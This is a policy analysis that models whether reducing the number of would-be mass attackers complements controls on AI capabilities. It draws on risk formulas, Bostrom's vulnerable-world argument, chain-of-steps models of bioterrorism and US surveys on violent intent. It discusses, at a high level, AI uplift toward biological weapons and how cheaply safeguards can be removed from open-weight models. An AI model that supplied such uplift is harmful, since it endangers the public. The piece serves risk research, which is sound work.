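# Reducing the number of would-be attackers as a complement to controls on AI capabilities

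## What attackers need, and where prevention can act

Preventing mass violence can mean limiting what attackers are able to do or reducing the number of people who want to attack. Policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has concentrated on limiting abilities. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, verify who their users are, and sometimes withhold a model from the public. Work on reducing the number of attackers is older, and much of it comes from policing, psychology, schools and social services. Practitioners try to reduce the grievances behind violence, help members of violent movements leave, and recognise someone who is preparing an attack in time to intervene. Both approaches are relevant to AI because it may give dangerous abilities to people who lacked them, and the resulting harm depends partly on how many of those people want to do harm.

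A would-be attacker is a person who wants to cause mass harm and would try if they thought they could. The pool is all such people. Mass harm means the deliberate killing or injury of many people, from a shooting with tens of victims to an epidemic with millions. The scale matters because a shooting takes little training, whereas releasing a dangerous pathogen has so far taken a great deal.

### Intent, ability and opportunity

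An attack requires someone who wants to carry it out and has the ability and opportunity to do so. Intelligence agencies have traditionally rated threats by intention and capability, a model that goes back to the political scientist J. David Singer. *Intelligence Agencies’ Threat Assessment on Terrorism-Based Threats*, which tests the model against the attacks of 11 September 2001, concludes that both factors matter but are not enough for judging terrorist organisations. Opportunity is the natural addition, because a person with the motive and the knowledge may still never get access to a laboratory. It covers materials, premises, free time, an unguarded target and the absence of anyone who intervenes.

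Risk analysts divide the matter a little differently. According to *Danger Zone*, a survey of more than 60 articles and reports, the literature on terrorism mostly treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a version that is easier to calculate with:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

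The attempt rate is the number of attacks people try in a given period, the success rate is the share that work, and severity is the harm done by an attack that works. Expected harm is the product of these three terms, so halving any one of them halves the expected harm if the other two stay the same.

The attempt rate depends on ability as well as intent, because people seldom try what they believe to be hopeless. AI could therefore raise the number of attempts even if the number of would-be attackers stayed the same. Kempkey and colleagues expect, with moderate confidence, that AI help with planning will raise both the attempt rate and the success rate, because it enlarges the set of people capable of an attack and improves their plans. They consider greater severity no more than a realistic possibility, because physical obstacles remain. Their ratings cover the direction of each change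 but not its size.

### Two groups that have hardly overlapped

The central worry about AI and mass killing is that AI could give more people the ability to carry it out. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes this risk for chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Someone with the right training could make some of these weapons on a modest budget, without especially scarce materials. Only a small share of the population has that training, and fewer still would also want to use it this way. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through dedicated, interactive advice, exchanging pictures and video during the work. If an AI model could take the expert's place, every would-be attacker with access to the model would have an adviser, and the number of people able to deploy such a weapon would multiply.

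*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating the likelihood of disasters that have never happened, restates Karnofsky's argument in terms of two groups of people. One group knows how to make a biological weapon, the other wants to make and use one, and the two have "little to no overlap". AI could give the second group the knowledge it lacks. This version is slightly stronger than Karnofsky's, which allows for a small overlap.

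Past attacks support Karnofsky's point. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, names three cases of attackers who had both skill and the will to kill. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years as the Unabomber. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. None of them used a contagious agent because, Amodei argues, even they could not make or obtain one. Their attacks killed far fewer people than the thousands or millions that the argument is about.

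Amodei also suggests that the overlap is so small because ability and motive may be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament, a promising career and a lot to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers at great risk to themselves. AI would break the correlation by giving an angry, unskilled person an expert's ability. Amodei presents the correlation as a possibility, and his argument rests on what such an expert is probably like, which is weaker evidence than a measured correlation. Both he and Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, have a stake in the company, though it is not obvious how that would bias them on this question.

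Contagious attacks may also be absent because few violent people want that kind of weapon. Amodei calls this the best objection to his view and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A pathogen may infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not suit the military fantasies of many attackers. It might also require months of patient work that most disturbed individuals could not sustain, even with an AI system guiding every step. Amodei answers that this protection would be flimsy. Motives change, ideological terrorists have shown patience (the hijackers of 11 September prepared at length), and one attacker with both the means and the wish to kill as many people as possible would be enough. Still, he thinks attacks probably would not begin as soon as they become widely possible, and he expects the danger to build up over some years and across millions of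 people.

The risk remains despite this objection, but for attacks that would kill thousands or millions, the would-be attackers who matter are those who would accept an indiscriminate weapon and keep working on it for months. They are presumably a small fraction of everyone who would commit a shooting, and estimates of their number are rough.

### Uplift and capability controls

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that only repeats what the person could have found in a textbook gives no uplift, even if its output looks alarming. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment for measuring uplift. Researchers would instruct determined, reasonably talented people to produce and release a particular weapon. The participants would have a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps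 $50,000 and six months to spend. One group would have the AI model, search engines and textbooks, a control group would have only the search engines and textbooks, and the researchers would compare how often each group succeeded. This experiment is too dangerous to run, so researchers use safer and less direct tests.

The result would vary with the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes lone actors, who mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, from organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment to act on information. Insiders at a laboratory differ from both because they can get round the checks that stop outsiders.

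According to a September 2026 review, AI systems outperform experts on some digital tasks in biology, including designing DNA fragments, but practical laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. However, the randomised laboratory trial it cites used models from mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

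Capability controls keep dangerous abilities from attackers. They include model refusals, user verification and limited release. They also include DNA manufacturers' screening of orders, which controls access to materials rather than the AI system.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through a chain of steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, a user puts it to harmful use, an initial harm results, and wider damage follows. Controls on AI capabilities act on the first two steps by changing which capabilities exist and who has them. Other interventions might act on the later steps. Bernardi and colleagues think controls on capabilities will work less well over time. Training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years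 later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Some developers will release models without safeguards. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its files, a small team can cheaply remove its safeguards. Controls also get in the way of legitimate work, since a model without knowledge of virology can't help a virology student.

They therefore want society to act later in the chain as well. One option, which they call avoidance, is to make harmful use harder or less attractive, for example by limiting access to key resources or credibly threatening punishment. Reducing the number of would-be attackers would act at the same point, but by leaving fewer people who want to cause harm. Discussions of AI risk do not always consider this. Amodei's list of defences consists of safeguards on models, government action, and protection against disease such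 as vaccines and air purification, none of which aims to reduce people's motive to attack.

A person who no longer wants to attack is not a danger with any AI model, including one that no company can recall. But it is hard to find would-be attackers among the far larger number of people who would never attack anyone.

### Three levels of prevention

*Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* describes a scheme that specialists in violent extremism commonly borrow from public health. In this scheme, primary prevention works with a whole population, without singling anyone out. A typical example is a lesson on extremist propaganda for every pupil in a school.

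Secondary prevention is for people who show signs of risk. For example, a teacher might notice that a pupil has begun to praise a mass killer, and the school might find the pupil a mentor. Threat assessment, in which a team judges whether a person is moving towards an attack and decides what to do, often belongs at this level too. Tertiary prevention is for people already involved in violence or in a violent group. An exit worker might help a man leave a neo-Nazi organisation, find a job and make friends outside it.

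In practice the levels overlap. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2025), in *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children*, point out that many programmes take both people at risk and people who have already radicalised. The distinction is still useful because a programme's level determines how many people it must work with for each one who might have attacked. A school curriculum reaches enormous numbers of people, nearly all of whom would never have hurt anyone, while an exit programme works with a small number who are already known to have radicalised.

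### Holding violent views, acting on them, and stopping

Lewis and colleagues distinguish cognitive radicalisation, in which a person comes to support violent extremist acts, groups or individuals, from behavioural radicalisation, in which a person commits such an act or joins such a group. The two often go together, but far more people hold the views than act on them. The psychologist John Horgan, speaking at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, said that only a tiny number of people from radicalised communities ever become terrorists. A programme can therefore soften many people's opinions without preventing a single attack, if those people would not have carried one out anyway.

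The usual definitions also leave some attackers out. Lewis and colleagues, following the US Department of Homeland Security, define radicalisation in terms of violence meant to bring about societal or political change. Someone who wants to kill former colleagues, or as many people as possible, may have no such aim. The broader term "grievance-fuelled violence" covers attacks driven by a sense of having been wronged, whether the cause is political, personal or both. Amodei's disturbed loner would fit more easily under that term than in a programme built around ideology.

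A similar distinction applies to people who leave violence. Deradicalisation means giving up the beliefs that support violence, while disengagement means giving up violent activity, whatever one still believes. Horgan (2008), in *Deradicalization or Disengagement?*, drew on interviews he had conducted since 2006 with former members of more than a dozen radical and extremist movements. Almost all had disengaged, though some only temporarily, and he judged that none were deradicalised. People still use the terms loosely. Maiberg (2026), in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, notes that "deradicalisation programme" is an umbrella term for work that may instead aim at disengagement, rehabilitation or reintegration.

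Lasting disengagement is enough to reduce the number of attacks, even if a person's private opinions don't change. But the reason a person stopped matters a good deal once AI is available. Horgan describes several routes out, including arrest, expulsion by the group, disillusionment and a change of priorities, such as marriage or children. Someone who stopped because he wanted a family life is probably no longer a would-be attacker. But if he stopped because the police broke up his group, or because he never found a way to do what he intended, he may still be willing to try again if he thought he could, and expert advice from AI could convince him that he can.

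### The question

AI-enabled risk is the expected harm from attacks that would not have happened, or would have done less damage, without help from AI. If the number of would-be attackers fell by a tenth, the effect on this risk would depend on which tenth. A fall among people who would never have persisted with a difficult weapon would do little to prevent deaths in the thousands or millions. Whether any prevention programme can reduce the number who would persist, and what burden it would place on the other people it affects, are empirical questions. Restricting access to dangerous capabilities is the natural comparison, because it can lower the same risk without changing would-be attackers' intentions.

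## How much risk falls when there are fewer would-be attackers

If all would-be attackers were equally dangerous and every attack did its harm separately, the effect of a smaller pool would be simple to work out. Kempkey and colleagues multiply an attempt rate by a success rate and a severity. Splitting the attempt rate in two shows where the size of the pool comes in:

expected harm = number of would-be attackers × attempts by each × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

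Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, each makes one attempt every ten years on average, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and a success kills 20 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year. With 500 would-be attackers, it is 50. Halving the number of would-be attackers halves the expected harm whether a success kills tens of people or millions.

The result holds only if the people who leave the pool are as dangerous, on average, as those who stay, and their leaving does not change what the others do. Expected harm is also an average, which makes it a good guide to attacks that happen often. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, people may care more about the probability that it happens at all, which changes quite differently with the size of the pool.

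### The number of attackers in models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four factors to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. Its nine scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. It measures harm in dollars a year, so its results don't cover killing, but its models treat the number of attackers as something AI can change. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a shorter account of the same project, explains that the models separate the number of attackers from the attempts each one makes because AI could bring in new attackers or let existing ones strike more often. A single figure for the frequency of attacks would not distinguish between the two.

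Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI, using incident data and expert review. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The human experts covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, the team used estimates from an AI model that simulated five different experts.

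In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. All four factors contributed to the increase across the scenarios, and none was the main cause. Neither unskilled nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

The number of attackers was also one of the hardest things to estimate. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about chances of success. The AI model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

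An attacker in these models is someone who actually launches attacks, so an increase in attackers does not show that more people want to do harm. The models also treat the factors as independent. A commenter on the shorter account doubted this, suggesting that attacks could increase disproportionately once a kind of attack becomes rewarding enough. Most people who want to kill are not after money, but a similar link seems likely for them, because one visible success could persuade others that an attack could succeed.

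### The chance that anyone succeeds

Let N be the number of would-be attackers and q the chance that any one of them succeeds within some period, such as a year. Each fails with probability 1 − q. If their successes are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The table shows what happens to this chance when the pool falls from 1,000 people to 500.

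| Chance of success per person (q) | At least one success, N = 1,000 | At least one success, N = 500 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

If each would-be attacker is very unlikely to succeed, halving their number roughly halves the chance of a successful attack, because the chance that two or more would succeed is negligible. If success is fairly easy, cutting the number from 1,000 to 500 barely reduces that chance, because 500 people are almost certain to include one who succeeds.

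The expected number of successes still halves in every row, falling from ten to five in the last. If each success is a shooting that kills 20 people, the smaller pool saves 100 lives. But if the first success would kill most of the people who could ever die from such attacks, preventing later successes gains very little.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a risk in the range where halving the number of would-be attackers seems to work well. Its model starts from the number of people with the resources and intent to carry out an attack. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase equals 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies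 about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

On these figures, halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the yearly chance from 1.0% to about 0.5% and avoid around 7,000 expected deaths a year. That would be a large benefit, but the risk would still be more than three times the 0.15% without AI. Returning to 0.15% would require an 85% fall in the number of would-be attackers.

### Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual

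The philosopher Nick Bostrom is much more pessimistic about reducing numbers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Some people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. The world has what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability if a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that these people would almost certainly devastate civilisation, given roughly today's limits on policing and surveillance. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

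Bostrom illustrates the idea with an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One bomb would destroy a city and leave civilisation standing, but he thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. In another scenario, a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to make a biological agent. That is much harder than making the bomb, but one successful team could kill billions with a single release.

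Bostrom doubts that changing what people want, which he calls "preference modification", would do much about Type-1 vulnerabilities. Some of them need only one person with the ability and the motive. In those cases, cutting the number of such people from 1,000 to 500, or even to two, would prevent nothing. The number would have to fall to zero, which may be completely infeasible. Other vulnerabilities need more people, perhaps one in each of several hundred cities, but he still considers that a very low threshold.

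Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a new technology. Bostrom suggests treating several orders of magnitude as about equally likely. For example, an invention that lets an average person kill at least a million people is roughly as likely to let them kill one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Halving the number of would-be attackers prevents devastation only if the number required lies between half the original number and all of it. He thinks halving is more likely to reduce the risk by 5% or 10% than by anything near 50%.

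Bostrom does not show how he arrived at this range, but a short calculation reproduces it. What follows is a reconstruction. Let N be the size of the residual and K the number of attackers needed for devastation, and assume that everyone in the residual who tries will succeed. A Type-1 vulnerability exists only if K is no greater than N. Suppose K is log-uniform between 1 and N, meaning that it is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on. Halving the residual prevents devastation only when K lies above N/2, and the share of cases in that band is:

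relative fall in risk = log 2 / log N

For N = 1,000 this is 10%, and for N = 1,000,000 it is 5%. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual. That would be over 8,000 people today, and for N = 8,000 the formula gives a little under 8%.

To halve the risk in the same calculation, N would have to fall to its square root. A residual of 1,000 people would have to drop to about 32, and a residual of a million to 1,000. Bostrom concludes that preference modification could usefully add to other measures but would at best offer very partial protection, except early in a technology's life if only a small, identifiable group can use it.

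### When the 5 to 10% figure applies

The reconstructed figure comes almost entirely from the log-uniform assumption. Halving the residual would halve the risk if K were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N, but would not reduce it at all if K were certainly 1. Bostrom's assumption is reasonable for an invention nobody has seen yet, because it reflects ignorance about the scale of the danger, but better information about a particular technology should replace it.

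*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that deaths from terrorism follow a power law in which an attack ten times larger is about three times less likely. Bostrom instead assumes that each tenfold step in destructiveness is equally likely. If new technologies followed the pattern of past attacks, the most destructive ones would be rarer than he assumes, and devastation would more often require many attackers. Halving a pool of 1,000 would-be attackers would then cut the risk by about 30% instead of 10%. But casualty figures are a weak guide to technologies that don't exist yet, because they reflect what attackers chose to do and how often they failed, as well as what their weapons could do.

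Bostrom's list of possible technologies suggests that reducing the number of would-be attackers has an even smaller effect than he gives. Every technology on the list would let one person kill at least a million people, so about 1,200 successful attackers would be enough to kill 1.2 billion. If the residual has 8,000 members and all of them would succeed, halving it to 4,000 would not prevent devastation in any of his five cases.

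Not everyone who tries will succeed, and this changes the argument where a single success is enough. If the chance of success is known and low, the top rows of the table apply and halving the pool nearly halves the risk. Suppose instead that nobody knows how hard the attack is, and q could be anything from one in a billion to certainty, with each tenfold range equally likely. Then 1,000 would-be attackers have a 36% chance of producing at least one success and 500 have a 33% chance, a relative fall of about 9%. This is close to Bostrom's figure, but it comes from uncertainty about how hard the attack is, while his comes from uncertainty about how many attackers it needs.

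His pessimism is therefore justified when the difficulty of an attack is deeply uncertain, but much less so when there is good reason to think an attack would be hard. If an estimate like the 1% yearly chance of an epidemic reflects knowledge that the attack is difficult, halving the number of would-be attackers would bring it to about 0.5%. If it instead reflects a belief that the attack is probably impossible for a lone person but has a small chance of being easy, halving their number would reduce the risk far less.

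The 5 to 10% figure also describes only the chance of crossing a threshold of more than a billion deaths or its economic equivalent. It does not apply to shootings with tens of victims, or to a poisoning or an outbreak that kills thousands. Each successful attack of these kinds adds harm, so the expected-harm formula is the better guide. Even in the scenario of easy nuclear bombs, halving the number of remaining attackers might reduce the number of cities destroyed from 1,000 to 500, which would save the people of 500 cities even though civilisation would still count as devastated.

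### A pool that changes size

These calculations treat N as a number that policy can lower or leave alone. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that people enter and leave the residual, and asks which experiences lead someone to join it. He proposes that totalitarianism, meaning both repressive rule and the ideologies behind it, radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. In his account, some people adopt totalitarianism's nihilism, while others become so disappointed in the world that they lose their empathy and come to hate humanity.

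Bostrom argues that stabilising a Type-1 vulnerability would take surveillance close enough to catch anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction, but he largely leaves aside the drawbacks. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually turns repressive, repression radicalises more people, and the larger number of would-be attackers makes civilisation more vulnerable. Surveillance would increase the overall risk only if the number of would-be attackers grew faster than their chance of success fell.

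Ćirković has little evidence that this happens. His main illustration is a novel, Cixin Liu's *The Three-Body Problem*, in which the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites an alien civilisation to invade Earth. Ćirković also cites scholars of totalitarianism on the morbid streak in totalitarian movements, but no study of people who have carried out or planned mass killings. Even the novel includes another route into the residual, since Ye's main collaborator, as Ćirković notes, is an American billionaire radicalised by extreme environmentalism.

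His argument for partial reduction does not depend on the novel. He accepts that deradicalisation might never bring the number of would-be attackers to zero, but thinks it would still delay a successful attack. The length of the delay depends on how easy the attack is. If successes come at random at a steady rate, halving the number of would-be attackers doubles the average wait for the first one. For 1,000 would-be attackers who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success a year, the average wait rises from 100 years to 200, which might be long enough to develop good defences. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it rises from about five weeks to ten.

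Ćirković also suggests that even a Type-1 attack probably requires some minimum number of people working together. If so, shrinking the pool could reduce risk more than the simple formulas imply. A pool of 1,000 people contains about 32 times as many possible five-person teams as a pool of 500. The real difference would be smaller, because people with the same violent aims look for each other rather than meeting at random. An AI system that could stand in for missing team members would remove much of this protection.

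The residual could also grow without any repression. Bostrom points out that after one city had been destroyed, everyone would know that such an attack was possible, and he thinks this makes it especially plausible that others would choose to do the same. A programme that prevents the first attack may therefore also prevent some later ones by people who would have got the idea from it. Neither Bostrom nor Ćirković estimates the size of this effect.

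### Skill, resources and the number of steps

Real attackers differ enormously in what they can do. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson compare the biological threat from many people with few resources to that from a handful of powerful actors. They model an attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a typical chain in which an actor forms a harmful intention, has a biological idea, turns it into data such as a genome, turns the data into something living, cultures and tests it, and releases it.

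Sandberg and Nelson make two main assumptions. The first is that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power, meaning things like skill and resources, along a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve. The chance is close to zero for actors with little power, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest. The second is that power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson also treat the steps as independent, so if all the steps are equally hard, an actor who passes one with probability s completes n of them with probability s^n.

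Adding steps to an attack cuts a weak actor's chance of success by a much larger proportion than a strong actor's. In an invented example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. If every actor makes one attempt, the expected numbers of successful attacks are as follows.

| Length of chain | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Fall in total if half the weak actors leave |
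|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps | 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.1% |
| Two steps | 100 | 8.1 | 46% |

Nearly all the danger comes from the ten strong actors when an attack takes six steps, but it comes mostly from the many weak actors when it takes two. Sandberg and Nelson likewise conclude that the expected perpetrator of a biological attack would be highly powered, despite being far outnumbered by weak actors. They add that weak actors can quickly become the likelier source as the number of necessary steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits actors.

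Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, summarises Sandberg and Nelson's paper as arguing that weak actors, as a class, pose most of the danger. This fits a chain that has become short, but Sandberg and Nelson conclude the reverse about a long one.

Montague himself thinks one step is far harder than the rest. He argues that to cause a global catastrophe, an organism would have to spread by itself and be new to the people defending against it. How it spreads depends mostly on the environment, so nobody could calculate this from its design, and finding out would take slow, expensive testing. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones. In his view, AI would not remove the difficulty, because intelligence cannot substitute for missing data about the real world. If he is right, only highly resourced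 actors who intend harm could succeed.

If Montague is right, helping thousands of isolated individuals give up violence would barely reduce the risk of a global biological catastrophe. But his ratios are judgements, not measurements, and his argument concerns novel organisms with worldwide effects, so it is much less reassuring about an outbreak that kills thousands.

Others expect poorly resourced actors to matter much more. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and holds that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. It concludes that policy should make access harder for poorly resourced actors, through DNA synthesis screening, safeguards on AI models and more intelligence work. If this view is right, the number of would-be attackers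 matters more as the technology spreads, because people who cannot carry out an attack add nothing to the risk until the technology reaches them. But if there are so many of them, a modest reduction could still leave more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

Nelson has since warned against concentrating on such people. In an article that Al Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, say that work on AI and biological risk focuses too much on the lone terrorist with a virus and not enough on threats from states and terrorist groups. Casework with individuals might reach some members of a terrorist group, but it would have no obvious effect on a government's weapons programme.

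### Who leaves the pool

When would-be attackers differ this much, expected harm has to be calculated as a sum over individuals, each with their own number of attempts, chance of success and likely harm. Someone who leaves the pool removes only their own share of the total. In the six-step example, the expected number of successful attacks would fall by 0.1% if 5,000 weak actors gave up violence, and by about 10% if just one of the ten strong actors did. A prevention programme that mostly reached unskilled people could therefore shrink the pool a great deal and barely change the risk.

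Bostrom similarly describes the danger as coming from the overlap between the apocalyptic residual and the people with the power to act. AI can enlarge that overlap even if the residual stays the same. Suppose that in the six-step example AI raised the weak actors' chance of passing each step from 10% to 50% and did nothing for the strong ones. The weak actors would then account for about 156 expected successes, compared with 5.3 for the strong actors. Halving the number of weak actors, which would have made little difference before, would now cut the total by 48%.

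A single hard step could prevent this. If AI made success certain at five of the six steps but left each weak actor with a 1 in 100,000 chance at the remaining one, the 10,000 of them together would contribute only 0.1 expected successes, and halving their number would lower the total by about 1%. In biology, practical laboratory work is an obvious candidate, since the September 2026 review found that it remains a substantial barrier. A cyberattack has no laboratory stage, which may partly explain why Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

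The drop in risk also depends on how much harm the person could have caused. If someone with a rifle and no scientific training gives up the idea of killing, the expected number of deaths from shootings falls, but the risk of an epidemic stays the same unless AI would have helped him complete the steps he could not manage himself.

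## How many people want to cause mass harm, and who they are

Nobody knows how many would-be attackers there are, and estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. People planning a massacre have good reason to hide it, so researchers either survey large samples of ordinary people about violent thoughts and wishes or study people who have already attacked. The surveys produce estimates in the millions for the United States alone. Known attackers are so few that a set of a hundred cases may have to span decades and several countries.

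### What people say in surveys

The widest measures concern shooting a single person. In 2025 researchers at the University of Michigan surveyed about 7,000 US adults and found that 7.3% had at some time thought seriously about shooting someone else, and 3.3% had thought about it in the past year. According to Gavin's *Thoughts don't kill people*, the university's account of the study, 51% of those with such thoughts had an enemy in mind and 14% a government official or employee. A quarter had thought of shooting someone they did not know, which could mean a stranger they had argued with or people in a public place. Only thoughts of shooting people in a public place come close to an intent to cause mass harm, even on the scale of tens of victims.

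Far fewer people had acted on thoughts of shooting someone. Gizmodo's *Here’s How Many Americans Have Ever Thought About Shooting Someone Else* reports that 1.6% of all respondents had considered getting a gun to shoot someone, and 0.6%, or roughly 40 people in the sample, had taken a gun somewhere intending to shoot someone. About a fifth of those with such thoughts had told somebody, which gives others a chance to intervene.

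Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) asked about killing for a political purpose in *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*. They have surveyed the same national sample every year since 2022, and 8,248 people took part in May and June 2025. Respondents first rated whether force or violence was justified for a list of political objectives. The 22% who answered "never" for every objective were not asked about their own willingness. The rest imagined a situation in which they thought violence was justified to advance an important objective, and said how willing they would be to kill a person. Of the whole sample, 1.8% were very or completely willing and another 3.8% were somewhat willing. A year earlier, 2.0% had been very or completely willing, so the change of president made little difference.

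*Support for authoritarianism and use of force*, which draws on the same survey, narrows the question to violence in the current year over the US government's enforcement of its policies. About 2.1% of respondents were very or completely willing to use violence to support that enforcement, and 2.7% to oppose it. The questionnaire defined violence as physical force that could cause pain or injury, which would include a hard shove at a protest.

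### The Need for Chaos scale

None of these questions is about killing large numbers of people. The closest survey measure is the Need for Chaos scale, which political scientists developed to explain why some people spread hostile rumours about politicians of every party. In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) define the need as a desire to start afresh by destroying the established order. They argue that it arises when people who want to dominate others feel marginalised by society.

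Respondents rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues gave the scale to more than 12,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia in late 2018 and early 2019. They sorted respondents into four profiles by their pattern of answers. The table shows each profile's average answers to the paraphrased statements.

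| Statement | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I get a kick out of natural disasters abroad | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| I fantasise about a natural disaster killing most of humanity so that a few can start again | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Society should burn to the ground | 1.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| When I think of our institutions, I want to let them all burn | 1.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
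| Our institutions are beyond repair and we must tear them down | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| I need chaos around me because I get bored without it | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| *Share of US respondents* | 69% | 10% | 17% | 5% |

Rebuilders are fairly hostile to institutions but get little pleasure from destruction. People in the High Chaos profile agree with every statement, most strongly with the one about wanting to destroy beautiful things. They made up 3% of the British sample, 5% of the American, 8% of the Australian and 10% of the Canadian. The only statement that involves deaths in the millions or more describes a fantasy about a natural disaster killing most of humanity, not something the respondent would do.

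Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, tested a German translation of the scale on 817 people. They too could separate enjoyment of destruction from a wish to rebuild, though people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. High scorers were more likely to justify political violence and to say they would use illegal or violent means for a political end. The mindset can change over time. When Petersen and colleagues retested people after intervals of five weeks to ten months, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.7, so people may move in and out of the high-scoring group.

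### Why these answers overstate intent

The United States has about 266 million adults, so even small percentages imply enormous numbers of people.

| Measure | Share of US adults | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Think violence is usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political objectives | 35.6% | 95 million |
| Have ever thought seriously about shooting someone | 7.3% | 19 million |
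| Fit the High Chaos profile | 5% | 13 million |
| Are very or completely willing to kill for a political objective | 1.8% | 4.8 million |
| Have taken a gun somewhere intending to shoot someone | 0.6% | 1.6 million |

If one in a thousand of the 4.8 million people who say they would kill for a political objective did so each year, the country would have 4,800 political killers a year, far more than it actually has.

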